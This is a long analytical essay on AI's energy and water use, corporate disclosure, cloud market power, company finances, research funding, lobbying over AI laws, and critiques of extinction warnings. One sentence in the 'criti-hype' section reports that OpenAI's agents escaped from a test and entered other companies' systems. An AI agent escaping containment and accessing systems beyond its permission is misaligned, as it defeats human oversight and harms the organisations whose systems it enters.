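Sasha Luccioni made some of the most careful measurements. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) found that the final training run emitted 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, counting only the power the chips drew while working, or 50.5 tonnes including equipment manufacture and the rest of the electricity. Both figures leave out earlier experiments. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the developers' own paper, the final run caused only about 37 percent of the project's computing emissions.

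It would have been hard to estimate BLOOM's carbon emissions accurately without Luccioni's access. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used a general method for estimating missing information and got the wrong figure, 220 tonnes, mainly because it assumed the wrong location and electricity.

Running BLOOM for the public on 16 chips produced about 20 kg of carbon emissions a day, so it would have taken more than three years to match the 24.7 tonnes from training. A popular chatbot needs far more than 16 chips, and its running emissions can overtake its training emissions much sooner.

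*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) compared 88 models on ten kinds of task. On average, a thousand uses took 0.002 kWh for sorting texts into categories, 0.047 kWh for generating text and 2.9 kWh for generating images. The least efficient image model used about half a smartphone charge per picture. General-purpose models used far more energy than small models built for one task, so a shop that only wants to separate good reviews from bad ones could save energy by using a small model instead of a chatbot.

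These numbers are too old to describe current products. The researchers also ran one request at a time, while companies save energy by processing many together, and the text models in the study wrote only ten tokens per request. The differences between tasks are more likely to still hold than the individual figures.

### How rarely companies publish figures

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined what developers had published about the energy use and emissions of 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Direct reporting peaked in 2022, when it covered 10 percent of that year's models, and fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers also examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models. In May 2025, 84 percent of it went to models whose developers had published nothing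 from which energy use or emissions could be estimated.

Without data, people repeat whatever number they can find. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 said that a request uses 3 watt-hours (Wh) or that it uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced these claims to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Hennessy was talking about the cost of a kind of product, not measurements of ChatGPT's energy use. A researcher then got 3 Wh by multiplying Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, by ten.

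The industry has also benefited from poor numbers. Boston Consulting Group claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent, based on its experience with clients, but did not publish the calculation. Google commissioned a later version of its report.

Disclosure had barely improved by the end of 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, that disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

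### Google's figure for a Gemini prompt

Three companies did publish figures for using their chatbots in the summer of 2025.

| Company | What it counted | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An average ChatGPT prompt | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.3 mL |
| Mistral | A 400-token answer | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL |
| Google | The median text prompt in the Gemini app | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |

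Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figures in a blog post and did not explain them. Mistral worked with the French environment agency. Google published the most detailed account of its energy measurements in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Google measured the power going into its machines and divided it by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the other processors and memory 0.06, machines kept idle for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02, for a total of 0.24 Wh. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh, so the company did not choose the most flattering method. The figure leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device. It also does not cover pictures, videos or long jobs for AI agents.

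Google reported a median rather than an overall mean, arguing that a few very demanding prompts would make the mean unrepresentative of typical use. It calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A median is a reasonable way to show what an ordinary question uses, but it can't be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten use 10 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh while the mean is about 1.2 Wh, about five times as high.

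Google also reported that the median had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. So the 3 Wh estimate, though it had a poor basis, may not have been too high for every chatbot of its time. Some of the fall could have come from moving most prompts to a smaller model.

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao told The Verge that August that Google's figures were misleading because they left out the water used by power plants and included only "market-based" emissions. Under market-based accounting, a company subtracts the clean electricity it has contracted to buy, even if its data centre draws power from a grid that burns gas. Google used 94 grams per kWh, while the local grids averaged 345. With the grid figure, a prompt would emit about 0.09 g, three times as much as Google reported. Such contracts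 can help pay for new wind and solar farms, so they deserve some credit, but readers need both numbers.

The objection about water makes a bigger difference. A study that Ren co-wrote attributes only about 15 percent of the water that AI consumes in the United States to the data centres themselves. If that share applied to Google, the total would be about 1.7 mL per prompt, which is nearly seven times Google's figure but still about a third of a teaspoon. The critics were right about the omissions, but a typical text prompt still had a small environmental footprint.

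### Cheap prompts and a large electricity bill

If people sent chatbots 10 billion text prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, the prompts would use 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Enlit World's April 2026 report on findings from the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at about 485 TWh, so the prompts would account for 0.2 percent of it. Even if the mean energy per prompt were five times the median, the share would be only about 1 percent.

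The rest goes to training, images, video, agents, and the ordinary computing that data centres did before chatbots. A company that quotes its energy use per prompt and a critic who quotes the total can therefore both be correct.

Data centres' total electricity use is growing quickly. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reported that growth continued despite tightening bottlenecks. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported the agency's November projection, which Asianet Newsable gives as 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Even the total for a past year is uncertain. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) cited a report that estimated 447 TWh for 2025 and forecast 565 TWh for 2026.

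Patterson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that data centres had become efficient enough to increase their computing capacity by 550 percent since 2010 while using only 6 percent more energy. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted that emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best methods. So far, emissions have risen. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates that training GPT-4 emitted about 15,000 tonnes, roughly 27 times as much as training GPT-3.

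Economists call it a rebound effect when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, cancelling some or all of the saving. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) concludes that improvements in AI now go into more capable models instead of lower energy use. This fits the totals, but the totals don't show how much of the growth is rebound, because companies might have built many of these data centres even if efficiency had not improved.

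### Water and the correction to *Empire of AI*

Water figures are easy to misread because "use" can mean two things. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a source. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. Power plants withdraw large amounts of water for cooling and return most of it.

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Hao confused the two and also made a much larger error. She wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, found the mistake by dividing Hao's figure for the district's annual water use, 5,097,946 litres, by its population. The result is about 0.16 litres per person per day, which is less than people need to drink.

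Hao (2025) investigated with a Chilean colleague and confirmed the error. A government document had given the district's consumption in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. The corrected calculation is:

5,329,584,000 litres for the data centre / 5,097,946,720 litres for the residents ≈ 1.045

The book now says the data centre could use more water than the entire population. Hao also changed a sentence about AI's worldwide water demand in 2027. She had written that AI could "consume" 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, but the Riverside study had projected that amount for withdrawals. The study's figure for consumption was 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about a tenth as large.

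The two still disagree about Cerrillos. Hao used 169 litres per second, the most that Google would have been allowed to draw. Masley thinks normal use would be about a fifth of that, because Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, used about that share of a similar permit. His claim that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500 combines the unit error with this estimate. Hao replies that there is no agreed figure for how far to reduce the maximum, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain, requesting 48 percent more for three data centres. "Could use" accurately describes a maximum, but Hao compares that maximum with what residents actually used, so readers would also want the likely figure.

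Undark (2025) notes that Masley heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, so he comes from a movement that many AI ethics researchers distrust, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Hao thanked him for the correction, and he praised how she handled it. The error persists in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water*, which equates 7.6 million litres a day with the community's annual use, when residents use that much in about 13 hours.

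Residents could object without the thousandfold figure because they had found the 169 litres per second in Google's own application, nine years into a drought. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Google would start the project again with air cooling, which saves water but usually uses more electricity.

### Who lives with the power plants and pays for the grid

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, but soot and nitrogen oxides mostly harm people nearby. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 can cause as much air pollution as 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York. The estimate is based on a model of the power supply, not on health measurements.

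Developers in a hurry may also build their own power plants. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had no air permit for them. The company argued that temporary turbines were exempt, and the county later issued a permit for 15. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* attributes this haste to companies' fear of losing customers to competitors with better models.

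Other electricity customers can end up paying as well. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to these payments for a single year, and utilities pass such costs on to households and businesses. During training, the power drawn by each server can also jump by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and all the servers working on a model do this at the same time. Smoothing out these jumps requires equipment that someone has to pay for.

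In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, Bateman and Masley (2026) discuss Masley's case that data centres don't use especially large amounts of resources. He is persuasive about national water use and about individual prompts. But a small national average doesn't help a family living beside gas turbines, and it doesn't show who pays for a new power line.

### What companies would have to publish

Most of these disputes are about facts that companies or utilities already have.

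| Dispute | Figures that would largely settle it |
|---|---|
| How much energy chatbots use in total | Mean energy per request and the number of requests, with text, images, video and agents listed separately |
| How much carbon training emits | Energy for the final run and the experiments before it, with the location |
| How far clean-energy contracts reduce emissions | Emissions calculated both from the local grid and after subtracting purchases |
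| Whether a data centre strains the local water supply | Water withdrawn and consumed at each site every month, alongside the permitted maximum |
| Whether households subsidise data centres | Each site's peak demand and the agreement on who pays for new lines and power plants |

Companies often say competition prevents them from publishing more. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food companies compete and still list their ingredients. The number of requests is probably sensitive, but an independent auditor could check it and publish only the total energy.

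*How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) considers ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends environmental labels and voluntary reporting. In February 2025, France and two United Nations agencies launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which offers companies tools for measuring their impact. Voluntary schemes mainly attract companies with good results to report.

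The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, though many open-source models are exempt. Developers must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. A separate EU rule requires data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, but the public sees only combined figures.

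The United States has no equivalent federal rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate reporting requirements in 2024, suspended them during a legal challenge and stopped defending them in 2025. California requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to start reporting their emissions in 2026. They must report a total for the whole company, but don't have to give figures for individual models or data centres.

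## Business models, market power and the funding of research

The data centres that use this electricity also give their owners power over other businesses, because most AI developers have to rent computing capacity. In the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that this dependence strengthens the largest technology companies whether or not their AI products work well. They want critics to ask less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's power is good for society.

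### From scarce chips to market power

The argument has four steps:

1. Since about 2012, developers have improved models largely by using more data and more computing power, so a competitive model needs an enormous number of chips.
2. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing that developers can rent. One estimate has the largest cloud companies hosting 60 to 65 percent of all AI work by 2030.
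3. The owners set the terms. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing and got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue.
4. Developers promise artificial general intelligence, which persuades investors to pay for still more computing and so strengthens the owners.

Newcomers in the cloud business have the same problem. CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has funding from the chipmaker Nvidia, but the documents it prepared for its 2025 share sale showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on competitors such as Microsoft.

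Brennan and colleagues conclude that the big cloud companies benefit whether computing stays scarce, which lets them charge a lot for it, or models become more efficient, which lets them deliver their own products more cheaply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's latest with far less computing. When the news unsettled the stock market later that month, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

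That is a reasonable reading of the day's prices, but a theory that predicts the same winners from opposite events is hard to test. Its individual steps are easier to check, and company accounts published in 2026 are relevant to most of them.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to file detailed accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if the accounts mislead them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

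Anthropic still made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short contracts. Such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) put the short-term agreements at $5 billion, more than 25% of operating expenses for the quarter. So even a very successful developer has to pay heavily when it needs chips quickly. But short rentals cost more in most markets, so the premium doesn't show that the sellers abused their position.

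Anthropic plans to replace these rentals with its own dedicated infrastructure. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reported that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and another $377.7 billion by the end of 2030. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, so without further growth the first set of payments would take all of it. The second set averages about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue.

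Two more quarters of growth at the latest rate, 47 percent, would lift sales above that level. The prospectus warns that the company "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Lawyers put such warnings in every prospectus, but here a lot depends on whether growth continues. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September and raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

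These figures support the first two steps of AI Now's argument but complicate the third. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has become large enough to build its own infrastructure, so not all developers are permanently dependent on the companies they rent from. But very few companies could commit $895 billion, and one or two more owners would do little to disperse power. Amazon and Google also hold shares in Anthropic, so they profit when it grows as well as when it rents from them.

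A reader can also find three different answers to whether Anthropic made money in the same three months:

| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.5 billion (15 percent of revenue) | Leaves out pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | Includes both |
| Net result | Loss of $23.3 billion | Adds, among other items, an accounting charge because the company's convertible notes rose in value |

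The net loss is the least informative of these figures, because most of it came from investors valuing the company more highly. A critic who describes it as cash the company spent is as misleading as a company that quotes only its adjusted profit.

### Why OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend on leaks for its revenue figures. On 29 September, Mills reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, and other outlets repeated the figure (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Nine days later, Mills explained that OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

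If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, which depend partly on who controls the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone converted OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's method.

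If OpenAI kept 20 percent of these partner sales, each $100 sale would add $80 to the converted figure, and a gap of $20 billion would mean $25 billion in partner sales. If it kept half, the same gap would mean $40 billion in sales. An outsider who doesn't know the share can't convert one figure into the other.

The conversion leaves profit unchanged because it adds the same amount to revenue and expenses. The $70 billion figure was therefore better for comparing OpenAI's sales with Anthropic's, and the $50 billion figure for judging what OpenAI had left to spend. Readers in September could not choose between the figures because nobody had told them which method they were looking at.

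Both figures are also annualised, meaning that they extend results from a shorter period to a full year. A company with $4.2 billion of sales in one month can report annualised sales of $50 billion, even if it has never earned that much in a year. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI combines subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune.

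### Which critics predicted weak demand

In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues called AI an "unproven technology with little market demand" and wrote that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." The technology writer Ed Zitron had made a similar case that February in an essay titled "There Is No AI Revolution". Doubts were common on Wall Street too. In 2024 Jim Covello, head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve.

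The prediction about demand was wrong. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. AI Now had argued that cloud companies push AI on customers by adding it to existing software and raising the price. That does happen, but it can't explain most of Anthropic's sales, because customers pay for what they use and could use less.

The prediction about profit has been somewhat more accurate. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, so profitable uses were closer than AI Now thought, but that was its only profitable quarter out of seven. OpenAI is further from profit, with an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore.

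OpenAI's growth has also reportedly stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below the company's internal target. OpenAI replied that its business was "rapidly growing" and that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. Part of its trouble is competition from Anthropic and Google, so its slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that customers are losing interest in AI.

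Critics who underestimate demand for AI can still be right that it is a bubble. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost money on lines that people used for more than a century. A bubble depends on whether investors have paid too much, and sales figures alone don't settle that. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* reported a warning that the AI boom was "primed to pop". Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform, describes weaknesses in the financial system that could turn an AI crash into a wider crisis. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, another report from the institute, Sherer urges governments to prepare now to refuse the companies' requests for rescue.

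In line with these concerns, one private company's sales can now affect the savings of people who have never bought its shares. On the day of the report about OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent and Nvidia's fell 8 percent, although Nvidia's chief executive had also just had a difficult Senate hearing.

AI Now also claims that promises of general intelligence keep investment coming. Anthropic's commitments show that developers need growth, because they have signed contracts that current sales can't cover. But twelvefold growth in revenue gives investors a reason to invest apart from those promises, and *Artificial Power* doesn't separate the effect of the promises from the effect of the sales.

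### Whether open models spread the power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that releasing AI models for download does much less to spread power than people assume, even though it means developers don't have to buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies had borrowed the word "open" from open-source software, which anyone with a laptop can read, change and run. But a company that releases an "open" AI model usually shares only its weights, the numbers that training produced. It keeps the training data private, and few people who download the weights could afford to train a comparable model.

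Widder and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a model lets people inspect, reuse and adapt it. But a release does not change who owns the chips, data and distribution channels, and the company can gain from it because outsiders find the model's faults and build tools for it without pay. Meta also kept some control over its Llama models through a licence that required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

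Open models have nevertheless become serious competitors. The DeepSeek model that matched OpenAI's in January 2025 was open, and in December 2026 Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, which Forlini reported was well received in its first few days. Customers who don't need the latest abilities can therefore switch to an open model, which limits what closed developers can charge. Anthropic's price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason, though she doesn't say how much of the pressure came from open models.

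The ownership of the new models supports Widder and colleagues' argument. A company that sells computing can profit from giving a model away. Amazon runs the world's largest cloud business and earns money when customers rent its computers to run Ergo. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, has invested in Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models.

Open models have weakened companies that sell access to closed models, but have done little to weaken the companies that own data centres. They have also made American control of the technology less secure, which someone focused on Silicon Valley could easily miss. Universities that want to study a strong model's internal workings are much better off too, even if they have to rent the chips.

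European companies show how limited this independence can be. In June 2026 Tech Policy Press ran a series by Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute on Europe's AI market and its ties to American systems and companies.

### Company influence on research

The same companies pay for much of the research on AI. In their 2021 paper "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco industry. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Just over half of the professors whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies.

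The percentage doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings. Internal documents released through lawsuits proved that tobacco companies had set out to create doubt about the danger of smoking. Nobody has found an equivalent plan in the technology industry. The closest evidence is that Google asked its own researchers to strike a positive tone, but they were employees, whereas a professor with a grant can publish without the funder's permission.

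Whittaker's 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture" describes a less direct influence. She argued that the breakthroughs of the early 2010s came mainly from applying old methods to much more data and computing power, which large companies already had. Academics who wanted to work on the most prestigious problems then had to use the companies' computers or work for the companies part-time. Researchers choose questions that their equipment and careers allow, so executives don't have to forbid any subject. Whittaker compared this with the American military's influence on universities during the Cold War. She also warned that a public computing service for researchers would probably rent its machines from the same companies.

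Birhane and colleagues (2022) found other evidence that fits her account. Among 100 highly cited machine learning papers, the share with an author at a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19. But company scientists also produced many of the field's best methods, so the high share partly reflects the quality of their work.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat compared the research subjects of five leading companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and analysed the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on testing and adjusting models before release, and paid less and less attention to problems that appear afterwards, such as bias. The researchers also found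 large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

Companies have a reason to avoid publishing on several of these neglected subjects, because they could bring lawsuits. But a developer also has the most to contribute before release, when nobody else can use the model, so it is natural for companies to specialise somewhat in pre-release research. The more serious problem is that universities can't easily study the neglected subjects themselves, because the companies hold the records of what people ask chatbots and what happens next. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to such data.

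### Who pays safety researchers and critics

Independent safety researchers also have wealthy backers. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major funder of safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

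Anyone who applied the Abdallas' standard to a professor with a Google grant would also worry about these connections, which may grow. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion charge in a single quarter for matching employees' donations. If a tenth of that went to safety organisations, they would receive $200 million, which is a lot of money for a small field.

Safety groups have nevertheless taken positions that Anthropic disliked. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Anthropic would not support without major changes. Funders may still influence safety research in subtler ways, such as by preferring work on how to build advanced AI safely to work on whether anyone should build it. But the disagreement over SB 1047 counts against treating safety groups as a branch of the industry, as Bender and Hanna tend to do. "Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast",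 a 2026 episode of their podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, accuses leading Democrats of getting closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters".

The critics depend on foundations, several of which also get money from technology fortunes. Pierre Omidyar of eBay funds Data Workers United, and the Kapor Center, an early funder of DAIR, draws on a software fortune. In October 2025, ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar's network pledged $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities. Google sponsored FAccT until 2021, when the conference suspended the arrangement over Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell.

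A foundation dedicated to reducing inequality has little reason to pay for a study of how AI helps the poor. This bias is milder than a company's, because the foundation doesn't lose sales if the study finds benefits, but it can still shape which questions researchers ask. A reader can check any of these groups by looking for results that its funders would not have wanted. Raji and Buolamwini's second audit passes this test because they reported that the companies they had criticised had improved.

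### Military contracts

Brennan and colleagues argue that AI companies also seek public contracts, often military ones, as protection in case private demand falls short. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, only slightly more than Anthropic now earns in a day. Contracts this size can't rescue a company with $895 billion of commitments, but they can help it win larger contracts and build relationships in government.

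Heidy Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers concentrate on whether AI could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and so neglect existing military uses of AI. These include surveillance, intelligence analysis and choosing targets, where an error can kill civilians.

Khlaaf and colleagues describe two ways commercial language models could worsen security risks. Developers train the models on text from the public web, including personal information, and anyone who obtains a model, including a hostile government, might use that information to track people. An adversary can also plant misleading material on the web for developers to train on. If an army later builds the resulting model into its systems, those systems will have the same weakness. The researchers conclude that governments may need to keep military systems and personal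 data separate from commercial models.

The paper mainly analyses possible attacks and doesn't show that any army has suffered one. It correctly points out that the limits many policymakers favour, which are based on training compute, would miss a small model that picks targets badly. But a government can guard against both biological weapons and unreliable targeting.

Companies' own restrictions on military work have proved unreliable. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after the Project Maven protests. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the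 Pentagon within hours. Anthropic could afford to refuse, as its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. But a supplier's refusal gives the public little protection if the customer can punish the supplier and buy from a competitor.

### What companies asked legislators for

Gebru accused AI executives of regulatory capture, telling Democracy Now! that they lobby for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". In May 2023, however, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models.

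Even then, OpenAI's private requests were more modest. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, industry and its trade associations accounted for two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023. Meta sent policymakers a 134-page document of suggestions. The article's author belongs to the safety community and wants critics to join it against the companies, but the meeting count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying.

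California's bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it let the state sue over catastrophic harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
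|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked for changes, got many of them, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported the final version but wanted a federal law | A co-founder criticised an early version; the company supported the final one | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating maximum fines of a tenth of the original level |

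OpenAI's record largely supports Gebru. The company asked for regulation in general, opposed the strictest bill and accepted a weaker one. In March 2025 it also asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, which is close to the self-policing she describes. There are good arguments for one national law instead of fifty state laws, but Congress had no comparable law ready to pass in 2024 and 2025. Pachocki's appeal for mandatory rules in September 2026 would be a real change if OpenAI's lobbyists supported a specific bill with penalties.

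The charge fits Anthropic less well, because it backed binding rules while its competitors resisted them. But Anthropic also had something to gain. SB 53 required practices that it already followed, so compliance cost it little and could be more expensive for competitors that were less careful.

The laws themselves show some signs of capture. Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan, and the state mainly checks that the company publishes and follows it. But the state can fine the company up to $1 million for a violation, a penalty that voluntary promises don't carry, and SB 53 doesn't stop an injured person from suing under older laws.

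Some investors make the opposite accusation, that safety rules are a form of regulatory capture because only rich companies can afford to comply. The three bills don't support this, since they apply to the largest developers and either exempt small ones or give them lighter rules.

Companies can also put pressure on the people who propose the rules. In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small non-profit that supported the bill, for its private communications about it. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, its opponent in a lawsuit, had funded the group. The same month, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the RAISE Act. In February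 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

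## Extinction warnings as marketing, ideology and distraction

The executives who lobby over these laws also warn that their own technology could kill everyone. Critics say that such warnings sell products, express an ideology common in Silicon Valley, and distract people from harm AI is already doing. A person could accept any one of these claims without the other two. All three could be true even if the warnings are accurate, since a company can profit from saying something true. The claims therefore don't settle how dangerous AI is.

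### Criti-hype

Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about critics who accept a company's predictions but say the results will be bad rather than good. Suppose a start-up claims that its app can read people's emotions from their faces. A critic who warns that employers will soon know what everyone feels gives the start-up free publicity, when testing the app might show that it doesn't work.

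Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, extended the idea to stories about AI firing nuclear weapons or turning everyone into paperclips. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's 2024 argument that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to research the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which isn't hurting anyone. This criticism doesn't apply to the researchers who audited face recognition or interviewed Kenyan data workers.

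Other writers now use "criti-hype" differently. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism by the industry and applies it to Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Vinsel's charge can apply to an honest critic who has believed a sales pitch, but Jones's version requires a promotional motive, which is much harder to show. Jones also writes that none of the industry's predicted dangers, including loss of control, has happened. He was wrong about loss of control, at least on a small scale, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and entered other companies' systems three months earlier.

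In either sense, the word assumes that the claim is exaggerated, so calling a warning criti-hype can't show that it is exaggerated. That has to be established separately by looking at what the system does.

### Gebru's account of the 2026 warnings

In September 2026 Gebru and Bender argued that talk of "rogue models" advertised the companies' products. On 1 October Gebru told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk were overblown. In November she told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" ahead of their planned share offerings and because they wanted defence contracts. She said they were now using it as "an excuse not to IPO".

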